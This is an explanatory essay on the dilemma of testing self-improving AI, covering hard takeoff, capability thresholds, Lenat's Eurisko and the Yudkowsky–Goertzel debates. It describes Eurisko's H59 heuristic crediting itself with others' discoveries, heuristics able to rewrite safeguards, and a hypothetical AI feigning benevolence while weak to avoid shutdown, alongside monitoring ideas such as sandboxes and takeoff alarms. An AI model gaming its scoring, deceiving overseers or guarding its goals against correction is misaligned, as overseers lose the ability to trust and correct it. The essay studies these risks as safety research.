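# Testing learning and self-modifying AI programs before they become dangerous

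## What is the dilemma?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) programs learn their behaviour from data or experience, and some can change their own code. Programmers cannot tell from the design alone everything such a program will do, so they run it and watch. The safest time to do that is while the program is weak. But nobody knows in advance how much ability makes a program dangerous, and a weak program may not show how a strong one will behave. Researchers who run increasingly strong versions may run a dangerous one by accident, but if they refuse to run them, they may never find out how such programs behave or how to make them safe.

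Much of the early discussion took place at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is its best-known writer. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from machines that make themselves ever smarter.

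### The terms

A *learning program* gets its behaviour from data or experience, whereas an ordinary program follows rules its programmers wrote. A spam filter that adjusts to the messages its user marks as junk is a small example, and the language models behind chatbots are very large ones.

A *self-modifying program* changes its own rules, code or parameters while it runs, or writes its own next version. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that edit their own code. It tests each edit in practice and keeps an archive of varied agents, so that later edits can start from any promising one. Many programs are either learning or self-modifying, but not both. A language model whose parameters the developer freezes before release is still a learning program, but it no longer modifies itself. "Running" a program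 here includes training it, because a learning program gains most of its abilities in training.

*General intelligence* is the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the domains that humans handle. A person can learn to cook, keep accounts and argue a case in court, but Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. A machine with general intelligence is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

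*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which an AI's improvements make it, or its successor, better at making further improvements. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that people use "self-improvement" for much less than this. A chatbot that corrects its draft answer improves the answer but not itself. A program can also get better at chess without getting better at improving itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* counts self-improvement as recursive if a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. *ReSI* (2026) gives the example of AIDE², a system for improving AI research agents, in which each accepted rewrite of the agent becomes the agent that the next round edits. Many systems are borderline. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its agents, but the procedure that proposes and judges the rewrites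 may stay fixed.

The loop can also be made up of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware working together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contrasts this with the usual picture of a single machine rewriting itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak loops of this kind, with people in them, are arguably already running. Further evidence is needed to show the strong form, in which AI systems do most of the work of finding, checking and installing one improvement after another.

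In a *hard takeoff*, an AI goes from modest to far superhuman ability too fast for people to respond. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, put the time at days or hours. For example, a program might make clumsy edits to its own code on Friday evening and surpass every human scientist by Monday morning.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a system could do serious harm or needs stronger safeguards. For example, the AI company Anthropic has a threshold for AI research and development that concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified this definition in April after readers found the wording unclear.

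### The argument

With these terms the dilemma takes the form of four premises and two consequences.

1. Progress towards general intelligence requires running learning or self-modifying programs.
2. Some version of these programs could do serious harm, perhaps harm that nobody could undo.
3. Nobody knows beforehand at what level of ability the danger begins.
4. Tests below that level may not predict behaviour above it.
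5. So whoever runs a stronger version than before risks crossing the dangerous level unawares.
6. And whoever refuses to run such programs stays ignorant of how they behave and of how to make them safe.

Premise 1 is false if researchers can reach general intelligence without running programs that learn. The most capable systems of 2026 all learn from data, which is good evidence that learning is the practical route to general intelligence, but weaker evidence that it is the only one.

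Premise 2 requires only that *some* version be dangerous. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues worried that a very capable system, even without malice, might find other uses for the energy and materials that people need to live. One can test the premise by asking whether learning and self-modifying programs have caused trouble during testing, and whether it was risky to switch on Eurisko, an early program that rewrote its own rules.

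The ignorance in premise 3 does not have to be total. If developers knew only that danger begins somewhere within a certain range of ability, and each new version raised ability by a small, measurable step, they could stop at the bottom of the range. This would not work if the range is so wide that it may already include present systems, or if a single step can take a program past it. So the premise depends on whether a self-improving program could gain ability suddenly, and on whether tests can show how close a system is to a dangerous ability.

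Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that the point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on a system's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own source code, neither of which is connected to how much safety work the programmers have finished. He also thought it prudent to assume that a runaway process could start in a self-modifying system *without* general intelligence, in which case being far from human level would not guarantee that a system is safe.

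Anthropic's experience suggests that the problem is also practical. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's safety policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. The company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That promise works only if the company can tell when it is approaching the next level. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review* reported that, after two years under the policy, Anthropic was increasingly unsure when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

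Premise 4 depends on whether safe behaviour in a weak system carries over to a stronger one. There is a particular reason to doubt that it does in systems that improve themselves, because a rising score shows that performance has improved but, as *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) stresses, does not show that the system has stayed safe as it changed.

Step 5 leaves developers and governments to decide whether a given run may go ahead. Premise 1 is not enough to support step 6, because running programs might be necessary for building AGI and still not be the only way to learn about its dangers. If mathematics or some other theory could reveal enough about those dangers, refusing to run the programs would mean giving up much less. This is why there is an old dispute over whether a theory of safe AI should come before experiments with weak AI.

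The argument does not depend on a hard takeoff, though one would make everything worse by leaving people less time to notice that they had run into the problem in premise 3. A comment under *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which discusses the book Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president Nate Soares, makes the same point about the gap between failures that people can learn from and failure that "kills the observer". Even if ability grows smoothly across that gap, people still have to draw conclusions about the far side from what they saw on the near side.

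### Three dangers that people confuse

Arguments about whether a test is "safe" often go wrong because the speakers have different dangers in mind.

In one case, a program gains dangerous ability during the run. This can happen only to a program that is still changing, through training or self-modification, so checks made at the start no longer describe what is running by the end. Yudkowsky's 2001 book proposes an alarm for a self-improving program left alone overnight. If the program normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, a counter should page the programmers, save the program's state and shut it down once 50,000 have occurred within 24 hours. The counter should check after every improvement, because a lot can happen in an hour. Yudkowsky conceded that the alarm would miss a takeoff that consisted of better improvements rather than more of them, as well as a program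 that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. Both gaps come from premise 3, since whoever sets the alarm has to guess where the danger lies.

A program can also do harm while it is still far from general intelligence. Software that can only break into other software could threaten hospitals and banks, and a test for human-like breadth would not detect it. The program either has the dangerous ability from the start of the test or acquires it in a narrow field that people forgot to check. The damage can be severe, but people usually survive to repair it and write a better test.

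The remaining danger is a program that passes its safety tests, is safe at its present strength, and becomes dangerous only when it or a successor grows stronger. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues thought that a broad range of designs might fit this description. They thought especially of a system with goals of its own, which might imitate benevolence while it was weak because its makers would otherwise destroy it and it could not achieve those goals. A weak system may also behave safely without pretending, simply because it lacks the opportunity to do what a strong one would do. Yudkowsky has since compared the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten dollars.

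Precautions that work against one of these dangers can be useless against another. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can affect, may contain a narrow hacking program, and it gives testers more time to respond if a program becomes more capable during the test. It does not protect against a program that behaves well throughout the test and misbehaves two versions later.

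### Why engineers cannot simply try again

In ordinary engineering, when a prototype fails, engineers can find out why and build another. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives the examples of a toaster and a line of code, which a programmer can rewrite and run again.

Engineers often work under premises 3 and 4. They often do not know the exact load at which a new structure will give way, and scale models can mislead them, so they find out by breaking things. Premise 2, in its strong form, rules this method out, because the first serious failure would leave nobody able to try again. Bostrom (2002), a philosopher at Oxford, drew the same conclusion about every risk of human extinction. He argued that people cannot rely on seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, so they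 have to act on foresight. Trial and error still works where people can recover from the harm, as they usually can with a narrow program.

Space probes are the familiar machines closest to the hard case, and Yudkowsky's essay uses two of them as examples. In November 1982 engineers on Earth sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a fix. The Mars Observer went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines for eleven months, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry very well, but no test on the ground had reproduced eleven months of weightless flight. Yudkowsky argues that with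 AI the gap between test and real conditions is wider and the understanding much poorer. The experiments that humanity can survive are, by definition, on systems that could not have killed everyone.

Such experiments may still teach something, and Yudkowsky denies ever having said they teach nothing, though critics had read earlier statements that way. A commenter on the forum LessWrong collected replies under *Irretrievability*. In one of them, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects to learn a good deal from trial and error before any critical attempt. Sam Marks, another researcher, adds that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give their developers some chances to catch and correct the problem.

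Rapid progress could prevent learning by trial and error even if no single failure were fatal. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that progress driven by AI itself could be too fast for institutions to learn this way. But the two camps mostly disagree about how much weak systems can teach us about strong ones. Both accept that they teach something, and that some attempt will be the first that counts. One participant in the LessWrong discussion remarked that the essay has no argument that could determine how much carries over. That seems right. The probes show that careful people with good theories and many tests can still lose a mission, which is a reason to take premise 4 seriously, but they cannot show how large the gap is for AI.

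## Was it risky to switch on Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules?

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed Eurisko between 1976 and the early 1980s. The program could rewrite the rules that guided its own work. In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that Lenat had taken a "real (albeit tiny)" risk of catastrophe by switching it on. No catastrophe followed, but that does not settle whether Lenat could have ruled one out beforehand.

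### How Eurisko worked

Lenat's previous program, AM, looked for interesting ideas in mathematics by following *heuristics*, rules of thumb about what is worth trying. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown traced AM's limits to its inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it uncovered. Lenat therefore set out to build a program that could also explore heuristics themselves.

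Eurisko, which Lenat described in the 1983 paper *EURISKO*, stored everything it worked on as a *concept*. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* compares a concept to a box with slots for different kinds of information. The concept for an energy gun in a wargame, for example, had one slot for the type of weapon and another that pointed to its range. A slot named Worth held a number between 0 and 1,000. The Worth of energy guns started at 500 and fell to 100 because many simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was immune to them.

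In Eurisko, heuristics were concepts too. Each had a Worth and slots for when it applied and what actions it triggered. So a heuristic that modified concepts could also modify heuristics.

Eurisko worked from *agendas*, which were lists of tasks, one for each broad topic, such as games or number theory. It picked a topic, took the task it had the best reasons to do and ran the heuristics that seemed relevant. Then it recorded the result and how long the task had taken. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, together with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

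Lenat gave an example of one heuristic changing another. A heuristic labelled H12 had run many times, which triggered a general rule that successful operators are worth generalising. H12 had a quick test for relevance, with conditions joined by AND, so all of them had to hold. Another heuristic replaced the AND with OR, so any one was enough. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Eurisko gave each new heuristic only some chance of taking effect, recorded how it did, and eventually kept the AND/OR heuristic and a variant of another.

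This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because the heuristics that survived changed how Eurisko produced later ones.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in a science-fiction wargame called Traveller. Players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, weapons, fuel and crew. Lenat typed in 146 concepts to describe the game. Eurisko then made two fleets fight in simulation, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the differences into new design rules for the next round.

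Most human players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko's side lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. That left 81 ships against 15, and a few more exchanges destroyed the rest of the enemy fleet. One opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

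According to the LessWrong encyclopaedia entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the organisers then told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered again. In his paper, which he revised after the second win, Lenat looks forward to the 1983 event.

The winning designs mostly exploited loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real navies. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, and every 12 hours or so he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and said neither could have won alone.

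Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that Eurisko also produced some novel designs for three-dimensional microchips. The program did less well in elementary mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of the 11 was both powerful and specific to the field.

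### What went wrong inside it

Some of Eurisko's failures now look more interesting than its successes. H59, an early heuristic that the program created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see why it scored so well. They watched it closely and found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, gaining credit it had not earned.

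Eurisko was hard to safeguard because its heuristics had full access to its code and could alter any safeguard. Lenat solved this with a small body of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. One heuristic said to delete all heuristics that the machine had written. By luck, that heuristic was itself one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

Eurisko was bad at rewriting the deeper parts of its own code. Lenat had stored the main control loop as concepts so that the program could improve it, but every attempt produced bugs. When it worked on ordinary code in Lisp, the programming language he used, it sometimes replaced a slow test for equality with a faster one that was not always correct. A few of these changes helped, but most did nothing or broke something. According to Lenat, large programs are so delicate that almost any random change causes an error.

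### The argument of 2001

Yudkowsky's argument is about what people could have known when Lenat first ran Eurisko. No system of its kind had existed before, and people did not yet know that this style of AI would lead nowhere, or that the computers of the time were too weak for human-level intelligence. As far as they knew, a hard takeoff was at least theoretically possible. Nothing in the design would have steered one towards a good result, and he wrote that the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible.

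Eurisko was new in that it could use its own output to improve how it worked, and a hard takeoff would need that kind of feedback loop. This is a stronger reason to worry than novelty alone, since every new program differs from earlier ones in some way.

Yudkowsky's view that the impossibility of a takeoff was the only safeguard is broadly fair for the moment when Lenat switched Eurisko on. Lenat looked through the results every 12 hours or so and deleted what he disliked. That would have stopped a slow drift in a bad direction, but a takeoff lasting only a few hours could have finished before he arrived in the morning. Yudkowsky proposed his overnight alarm for self-improving programs to deal with this gap. The protected code did not exist at first, because Lenat added it only after heuristics like H59 had shown the need for it.

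"Switching on" is a little misleading, because Eurisko developed gradually. Lenat first tried to make a program discover heuristics in 1976, and the results were repeatedly terrible. They improved over six years as he divided each heuristic into smaller slots. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, which made a random change more likely to make sense. He therefore had years of failures to learn from before Eurisko did anything impressive. This is much safer than starting a finished machine, but only if ability grows in steps small enough to notice.

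### The comparison with igniting the atmosphere

Yudkowsky compared Eurisko with the first atomic bomb. Some Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Yudkowsky wrote that the probability was "allegedly" three in one million before the Trinity test, and that calculations after the test proved ignition impossible. He found it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had regarded Eurisko as a risk at all, when physicists had taken such a small chance seriously.

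The history differs from this account in three ways. The main calculations came before the Trinity test of July 1945, although the paper he cites, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dates from 1946. Teller raised the question in 1942, and Hans Bethe soon worked out that such a fire could not sustain itself. The figure of three in one million is the highest risk that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have accepted, according to the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with him. It is not a probability that the physicists calculated, and Bethe later said that Buck had misunderstood Compton. The 1946 paper was less final than "proved impossible" suggests, since it ended by calling for further work.

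These corrections sharpen the contrast with Eurisko, because the physicists had a calculation to rely on before they ran the experiment. If a bomb heats the air enough, nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, but hot air also loses energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it, and the physicists found that the losses were greater at every temperature they considered. They could calculate this because they knew the relevant laws and had measured, or could estimate, the reaction rates, and because nitrogen nuclei behave the same way in the atmosphere as in a laboratory.

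Yudkowsky suggested that a self-improving program might have a threshold of intelligence similar to the critical mass of a bomb. For Eurisko, the same calculation would have meant estimating the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of further useful heuristics that each useful heuristic leads to. If k stays above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the one before, and if it stays below 1, the process dies out.

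Lenat's paper allows a very rough guess at how many new heuristics each existing one produced. He gave Eurisko 50 heuristics for mathematics, and in 500 hours it found 11 valuable new ones, or about one for every five it started with. A longer run might have found more, because a heuristic can be used again and again, unlike a neutron in a chain reaction, which disappears when it splits an atom. It would be more useful to know whether discoveries came faster as heuristics accumulated. Lenat gave no figures for this, but his account of the Traveller work suggests that they didn't. Eurisko ran out of things to try there, and after some days the shrinking Traveller agenda merged back into the general one for games.

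All these numbers come from running the program. Nobody could have worked them out in 1976, because no theory connected the design of a heuristic with the number of good heuristics it would produce. The nearest evidence was AM, which had found fewer and fewer useful ideas as its definitions grew longer. But AM could not write new heuristics, so its failure was weak evidence about a program that could. Lenat had good reasons to think the risk was tiny, since computers were slow and he had to type in so much knowledge by hand, but he had no calculation like Bethe's.

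### Should anyone build it again?

The question became practical in 2009, when a programmer in Russia who used the name cousin_it posted *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* on LessWrong. Lenat had never released the source code, and cousin_it wanted volunteers to write an open version. Yudkowsky replied that he was glad the code was unpublished and that rebuilding the program would not help humanity. Someone asked whether AI was really so easy that "ooh, cool" was only a short distance from "oh, shit". Yudkowsky answered that it depended how cool the program was. He wrote that if people kept making self-modifying programs slightly cooler, the series would one day end in disaster, but he didn't know how long the series was.

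One commenter thought the state of the field resolved the worry about not knowing where the danger begins. They cited a respected 2005 research paper in which a simulated monkey learned to use a light switch and a bell in a room of five squares by five, and said they did not expect the monkey to break out and take over the world. Another commenter replied that human brains are very similar to those of other great apes, yet humans can do far more, so weak results might not rule out a sudden jump in ability. The paper is good evidence that researchers in 2009 were a long way from general intelligence, but weaker evidence about how many steps remained, which was the subject of Yudkowsky's answer. His answer does not show that the next step was dangerous either. Without an estimate of the distance, it would count against every improvement to every self-modifying program.

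Other participants doubted that Eurisko had achieved much. Nobody had reproduced Lenat's results, and cousin_it wondered whether the program was like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. A commenter called asciilifeform suspected a "mechanical Turk", after the chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. When someone pointed out that Lenat had won the tournament, the reply was that he certainly had, but that the computer's part was an open question. A more moderate suggestion was that Eurisko worked as an assistant, exploring a large set of rules that few people had studied while Lenat recognised which of its findings mattered. This fits his own 60-40 division of the credit quite well.

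We now know that Eurisko existed. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how a discussion in November 2023 led to the discovery of the code in public archives, and the code repository *EURISKO* now has instructions for running it on a modern computer. To find out how much the program contributed to the winning fleets, someone would still have to run it on the Traveller rules without Lenat's regular pruning.

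asciilifeform also questioned whether anyone could do useful safety research before there was a working AGI to study. It was like trying to invent the ground fault interrupter, a device that cuts off the current when electricity leaks to earth, before discovering electricity. The comparison is fair in one respect, since engineers who had never seen an electric shock would hardly have known what the device was for. But electrical accidents left survivors who could improve the wiring, and the accident Yudkowsky feared would not.

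Lenat's experience with Eurisko supports asciilifeform's case for experiment, but it also suggests that researchers need not always wait for an AGI to experiment on. Eurisko was nowhere near general intelligence, yet by running it Lenat learned from H59 that a program with access to its own scoring system may raise its score without doing better work. He also learned from running it that a safeguard is of little use if the program can rewrite it.

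### Could caution be the greater danger?

A commenter called rwallace went further and argued that the fear of AI was the threat. He wrote that humanity was living on one planet with limited resources, and everybody was within range of everybody else's weapons. To survive, it needed better technology and much smarter software to manage that technology. If fear kept talented people from working on ambitious AI, humanity might miss its chance. He imagined a young researcher who would have rebuilt Eurisko and gained a crucial insight, but worried about blowing up the world and took a job making video games instead.

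Another participant replied that this story needs six things to be true together, and gave each a rough probability:

| What has to be true | Probability |
|---|---|
| Progress depends crucially on breakthroughs in managing complexity | 0.5 |
| Strong recursive self-improvement is impossible | 0.9 |
| Human-level AGI in the near future is neither dangerous nor possible | 0.9 |
| Somebody working on AGI is nevertheless crucial to those breakthroughs | 0.1 |
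| Worries about safety put that person off | 0.01 |
| The period in which science can make this progress is short | 0.05 |

Multiplying these gives about 1 in 50,000. Someone in the thread also suggests that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is enough to justify asking whether anyone is looking into it, and rwallace's worry falls below that threshold.

The method usefully shows how many assumptions the story depends on, but the result is very sensitive to the guesses. If the chance that safety worries put off the crucial person is 0.1 and the chance that time is short is 0.5, the total rises to about 1 in 500. Neither change seems absurd. rwallace could have used the same method against Yudkowsky. For a rebuilt Eurisko to destroy the world, the volunteers would have to get it working, it would have to become generally intelligent on the computers of 2009, people would have to fail to stop it in time,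 and its goals would have to be harmful. If a few of those probabilities are small, their product is tiny too. Yudkowsky never gave a number for Eurisko, so readers cannot compare the two risks. I would treat 1 in 50,000 as little more than a way to organise the disagreement.

The estimate also covers only the claim that caution could lead to human extinction. Caution is much more likely to do smaller harm, such as leaving a useful tool unbuilt or a lesson like H59's unlearned.

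### What hindsight shows

If a disaster would have killed everyone who could observe it, the fact that people are alive is poor evidence that the risk was low, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the gun was empty. One commenter used similar reasoning in a joke about why AI had made so little progress, saying that in worlds where it had made more, everyone was dead and nobody was there to ask.

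Lenat's account shows why Eurisko did not take off. Its attempts to rewrite its control loop failed every time, it ran out of useful discoveries in a given field, and it relied on a person to remove bad rules. Alex_Altair and colleagues add that people had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics by hand for every new field, which led Lenat to begin Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge. A faster computer would probably have brought Eurisko to the end of its agenda sooner without removing any of these obstacles. The risk of a hard takeoff was therefore negligible, and Lenat was right to run the program, even if he could not have proved this in advance.

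Most of these obstacles came from Eurisko's design. A program that learns its concepts from data does not need someone to type in 146 of them before it can play a new game, and a program that writes good code can change its own machinery without breaking it every time. Eurisko's failure to take off gives little more reassurance about such programs than AM's failure gave about Eurisko.

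## Should a theory of safe AI come before experiments with weak AI?

A commenter in the 2009 Eurisko thread doubted that anyone could make AI safe before there was an AGI to study. People had been arguing about this since the mid-2000s. The Singularity Institute wanted researchers to work out how to make a self-improving AI safe before anyone built one. Most people trying to build AGI expected to learn how to make it safe by building weak versions and watching them.

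### The case for theory first

The institute's main approach was *Friendly AI*, its name for AI with benevolent motives that stay the same as it improves itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped that researchers could guarantee what such an AI was trying to do, even if nobody could predict everything it would do or guarantee that it would succeed. They wrote that nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones.

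Self-modification makes this kind of knowledge much more important. An AI can replace a failed plan, but if it damages its own goals, it may no longer try to repair them. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought an AI might need to make a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophe. If each change independently carried a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. To bring that below 1%, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 million, and testers would need roughly 300 million trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that the risk was that low. Real changes are not independent, and an AI can check its own work, but the arithmetic shows why the institute wanted something closer to proof than to a good track record.

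The institute also had a reason to think that good goals would last. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse, because he does not want people to die. An AI that could correctly predict the effects of changing itself would usually protect its goals in the same way. It would protect bad goals just as firmly, so its makers would have to choose good ones at the start.

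On this view, experiment tends to produce ability without the understanding that safety requires. A programmer who tries many designs and keeps whichever scores best gets a more capable program but may not know why it works. Lenat ran into this problem with H59, the Eurisko heuristic that put its own name on other heuristics' discoveries. If programmers do not know a program's goal, they cannot check whether its next rewrite of itself keeps that goal.

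There was a little theory to build on. The Gödel machine, for example, is a design on paper for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. People already disagreed about whether anyone could prove such things about a program that runs on a real computer.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel is an AGI researcher whose open-source AGI project, OpenCog, the Singularity Institute helped to fund in 2008. For a while he also held the title of director of research at the institute. On 29 October 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He wrote that people influenced by the institute had filled his blog's comments with hopes that OpenCog would fail before it killed everybody.

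The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel had never seen a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself from what its supporters had told him:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into something with little respect for them.
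- Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless the takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He agreed that the argument made sense if one accepted its premises. He found the claim about random minds plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that point. He had no strong opinion on how a takeoff would turn out. He thought the odds would depend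 on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

His point about values is the weakest of these. Yudkowsky and colleagues also accepted that values change, and pointed out that an AI with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They worried that most *random* changes to a set of values make it worse. People have changed their values over centuries by arguing with each other, which is little evidence about errors in a machine that nobody can correct.

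Goertzel then set out his own plan:

1. Build some early AGI systems, such as "artificial toddlers", scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot servants.
2. Study them by experiment, paying attention to their ethics as well as their thinking.
3. Combine the results with conceptual work to reach a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics.
4. Decide collectively what to do next. Humanity might build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies.

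He thought most AI researchers would not object to this, but he understood why the institute's supporters would. If an artificial toddler could undergo a hard takeoff, it might destroy everyone before anybody had written the theory.

Goertzel was more afraid of malicious people getting hold of early AGI, or rushing to build something stronger. He also thought delay harmed people, because advanced AGI could cure diseases. One commenter had told him that going ahead without complete certainty was like committing the Holocaust. He replied that people who refused to build beneficial AGI because of speculative worries were killing his grandmother.

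### Why the speed of a takeoff matters so much

Goertzel and the institute both wanted a theory before anyone built a superhuman AI, but they disagreed about whether weak systems were safe enough to experiment on while developing it. Researchers can do these experiments if an artificial toddler would develop slowly and visibly into a dangerous AGI, but Goertzel's first step is reckless if a toddler might become dangerous overnight.

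In 2001 Yudkowsky had also worried about systems without general intelligence, but the institute's 2010 paper was more concerned with a later stage, when an AI first had humanlike ability in AI research. It warned that such an AI might reach superintelligence faster than people could develop safety measures, although it noted that improvements might get harder as the AI used up the easy ones. Goertzel also expected any hard takeoff to begin around the level of a clever human. So by 2010 the two sides' views were closer than their quarrel suggests, but they still disagreed about how clearly people would see AI approaching that level and how much time they would have once it got there.

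*Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015) gave the gradual view in more detail. It argued that a newly built AGI would have no experience, and only the resources its makers gave it. The AGI could not yet charm its guards or hide its intelligence, so the guards should be able to notice if it was rapidly improving itself, gathering resources or learning about warfare. The paper also argued that even the most extreme predictions did not have an AI going from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step. Developers could therefore intervene, and let the system grow only as far as they felt comfortable.

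This is a good argument about an AGI's first days, but it is less reassuring about later stages, because developers may feel comfortable right up to a level that turns out to be dangerous. Progress also took a different route from the one Bieger and colleagues imagined. They named learning to read and getting internet access as steps that would give an AI vast knowledge, and wanted developers to prevent such gains to avoid a fast takeoff. The developers of language models began by training them on enormous amounts of internet text. No hard takeoff followed, but these models also had little supervised infancy.

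### The exchanges of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, discussed the dispute with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel said he had been having the same conversation for years with different members of the institute. In 2010, for example, Anna Salamon told students in a class he was teaching that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she answered that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build one. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like way of thinking, then raise it with care. By his account, she fell back on the argument that any risk was too high given the stakes.

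Goertzel asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser said the view was common at the institute but conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it.

The concession matters more for the claim that disaster is almost certain than for the dilemma, which requires only a serious risk that nobody knows how to locate. Goertzel's reply about random minds also has a gap, because goals that look friendly in a toddler AI may not be the ones it acts on as an adult. One reader, who thought it strange that people called the argument unwritten, set it out in a few lines. It began with the claim that a hard takeoff would make an AI godlike very quickly, which Goertzel doubted.

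At the end of their exchange in May 2012, Goertzel said that people can start a large project on a rough intuition, but need either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria to stop someone else's. He thought the institute had only an intuition, and admitted that his own confidence in OpenCog also went well beyond what he could prove.

Muehlhauser also debated Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). Muehlhauser wanted the world to speed up research on AI safety and slow down research on AI ability. Wang had four objections:

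- The proposal rested on a speculative idea of what AGI would be like.
- Only actual research would show which kind of AGI was possible, and banning research because of imaginary risks could do as much damage as risky research.
- An intelligent system adapts, so its safety would come mainly from education and not from design.
- Yudkowsky's approach had serious conceptual problems, which AGI researchers had simply not bothered to criticise.

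The most fundamental point was about education. Wang thought the goals of an adaptive system would change with experience, whatever goals its designers gave it at first. AI designers would be like parents, who cannot guarantee at birth that a child will never become a criminal. A good theory of AGI education would require knowing how the system worked, and people would learn most of it from "baby AGIs".

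Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI would have a reason to protect its final goals even as it changed its plans, since it would be more likely to achieve those goals if it still had them later. He also thought that much safety work did not require an AGI. For instance, people do not know how to state what humans want, and philosophers and computer scientists could start on that problem immediately. When Wang said that safety could come only from more research on all related topics, Muehlhauser asked whether this meant scientists should try to make the H5N1 bird flu virus even deadlier.

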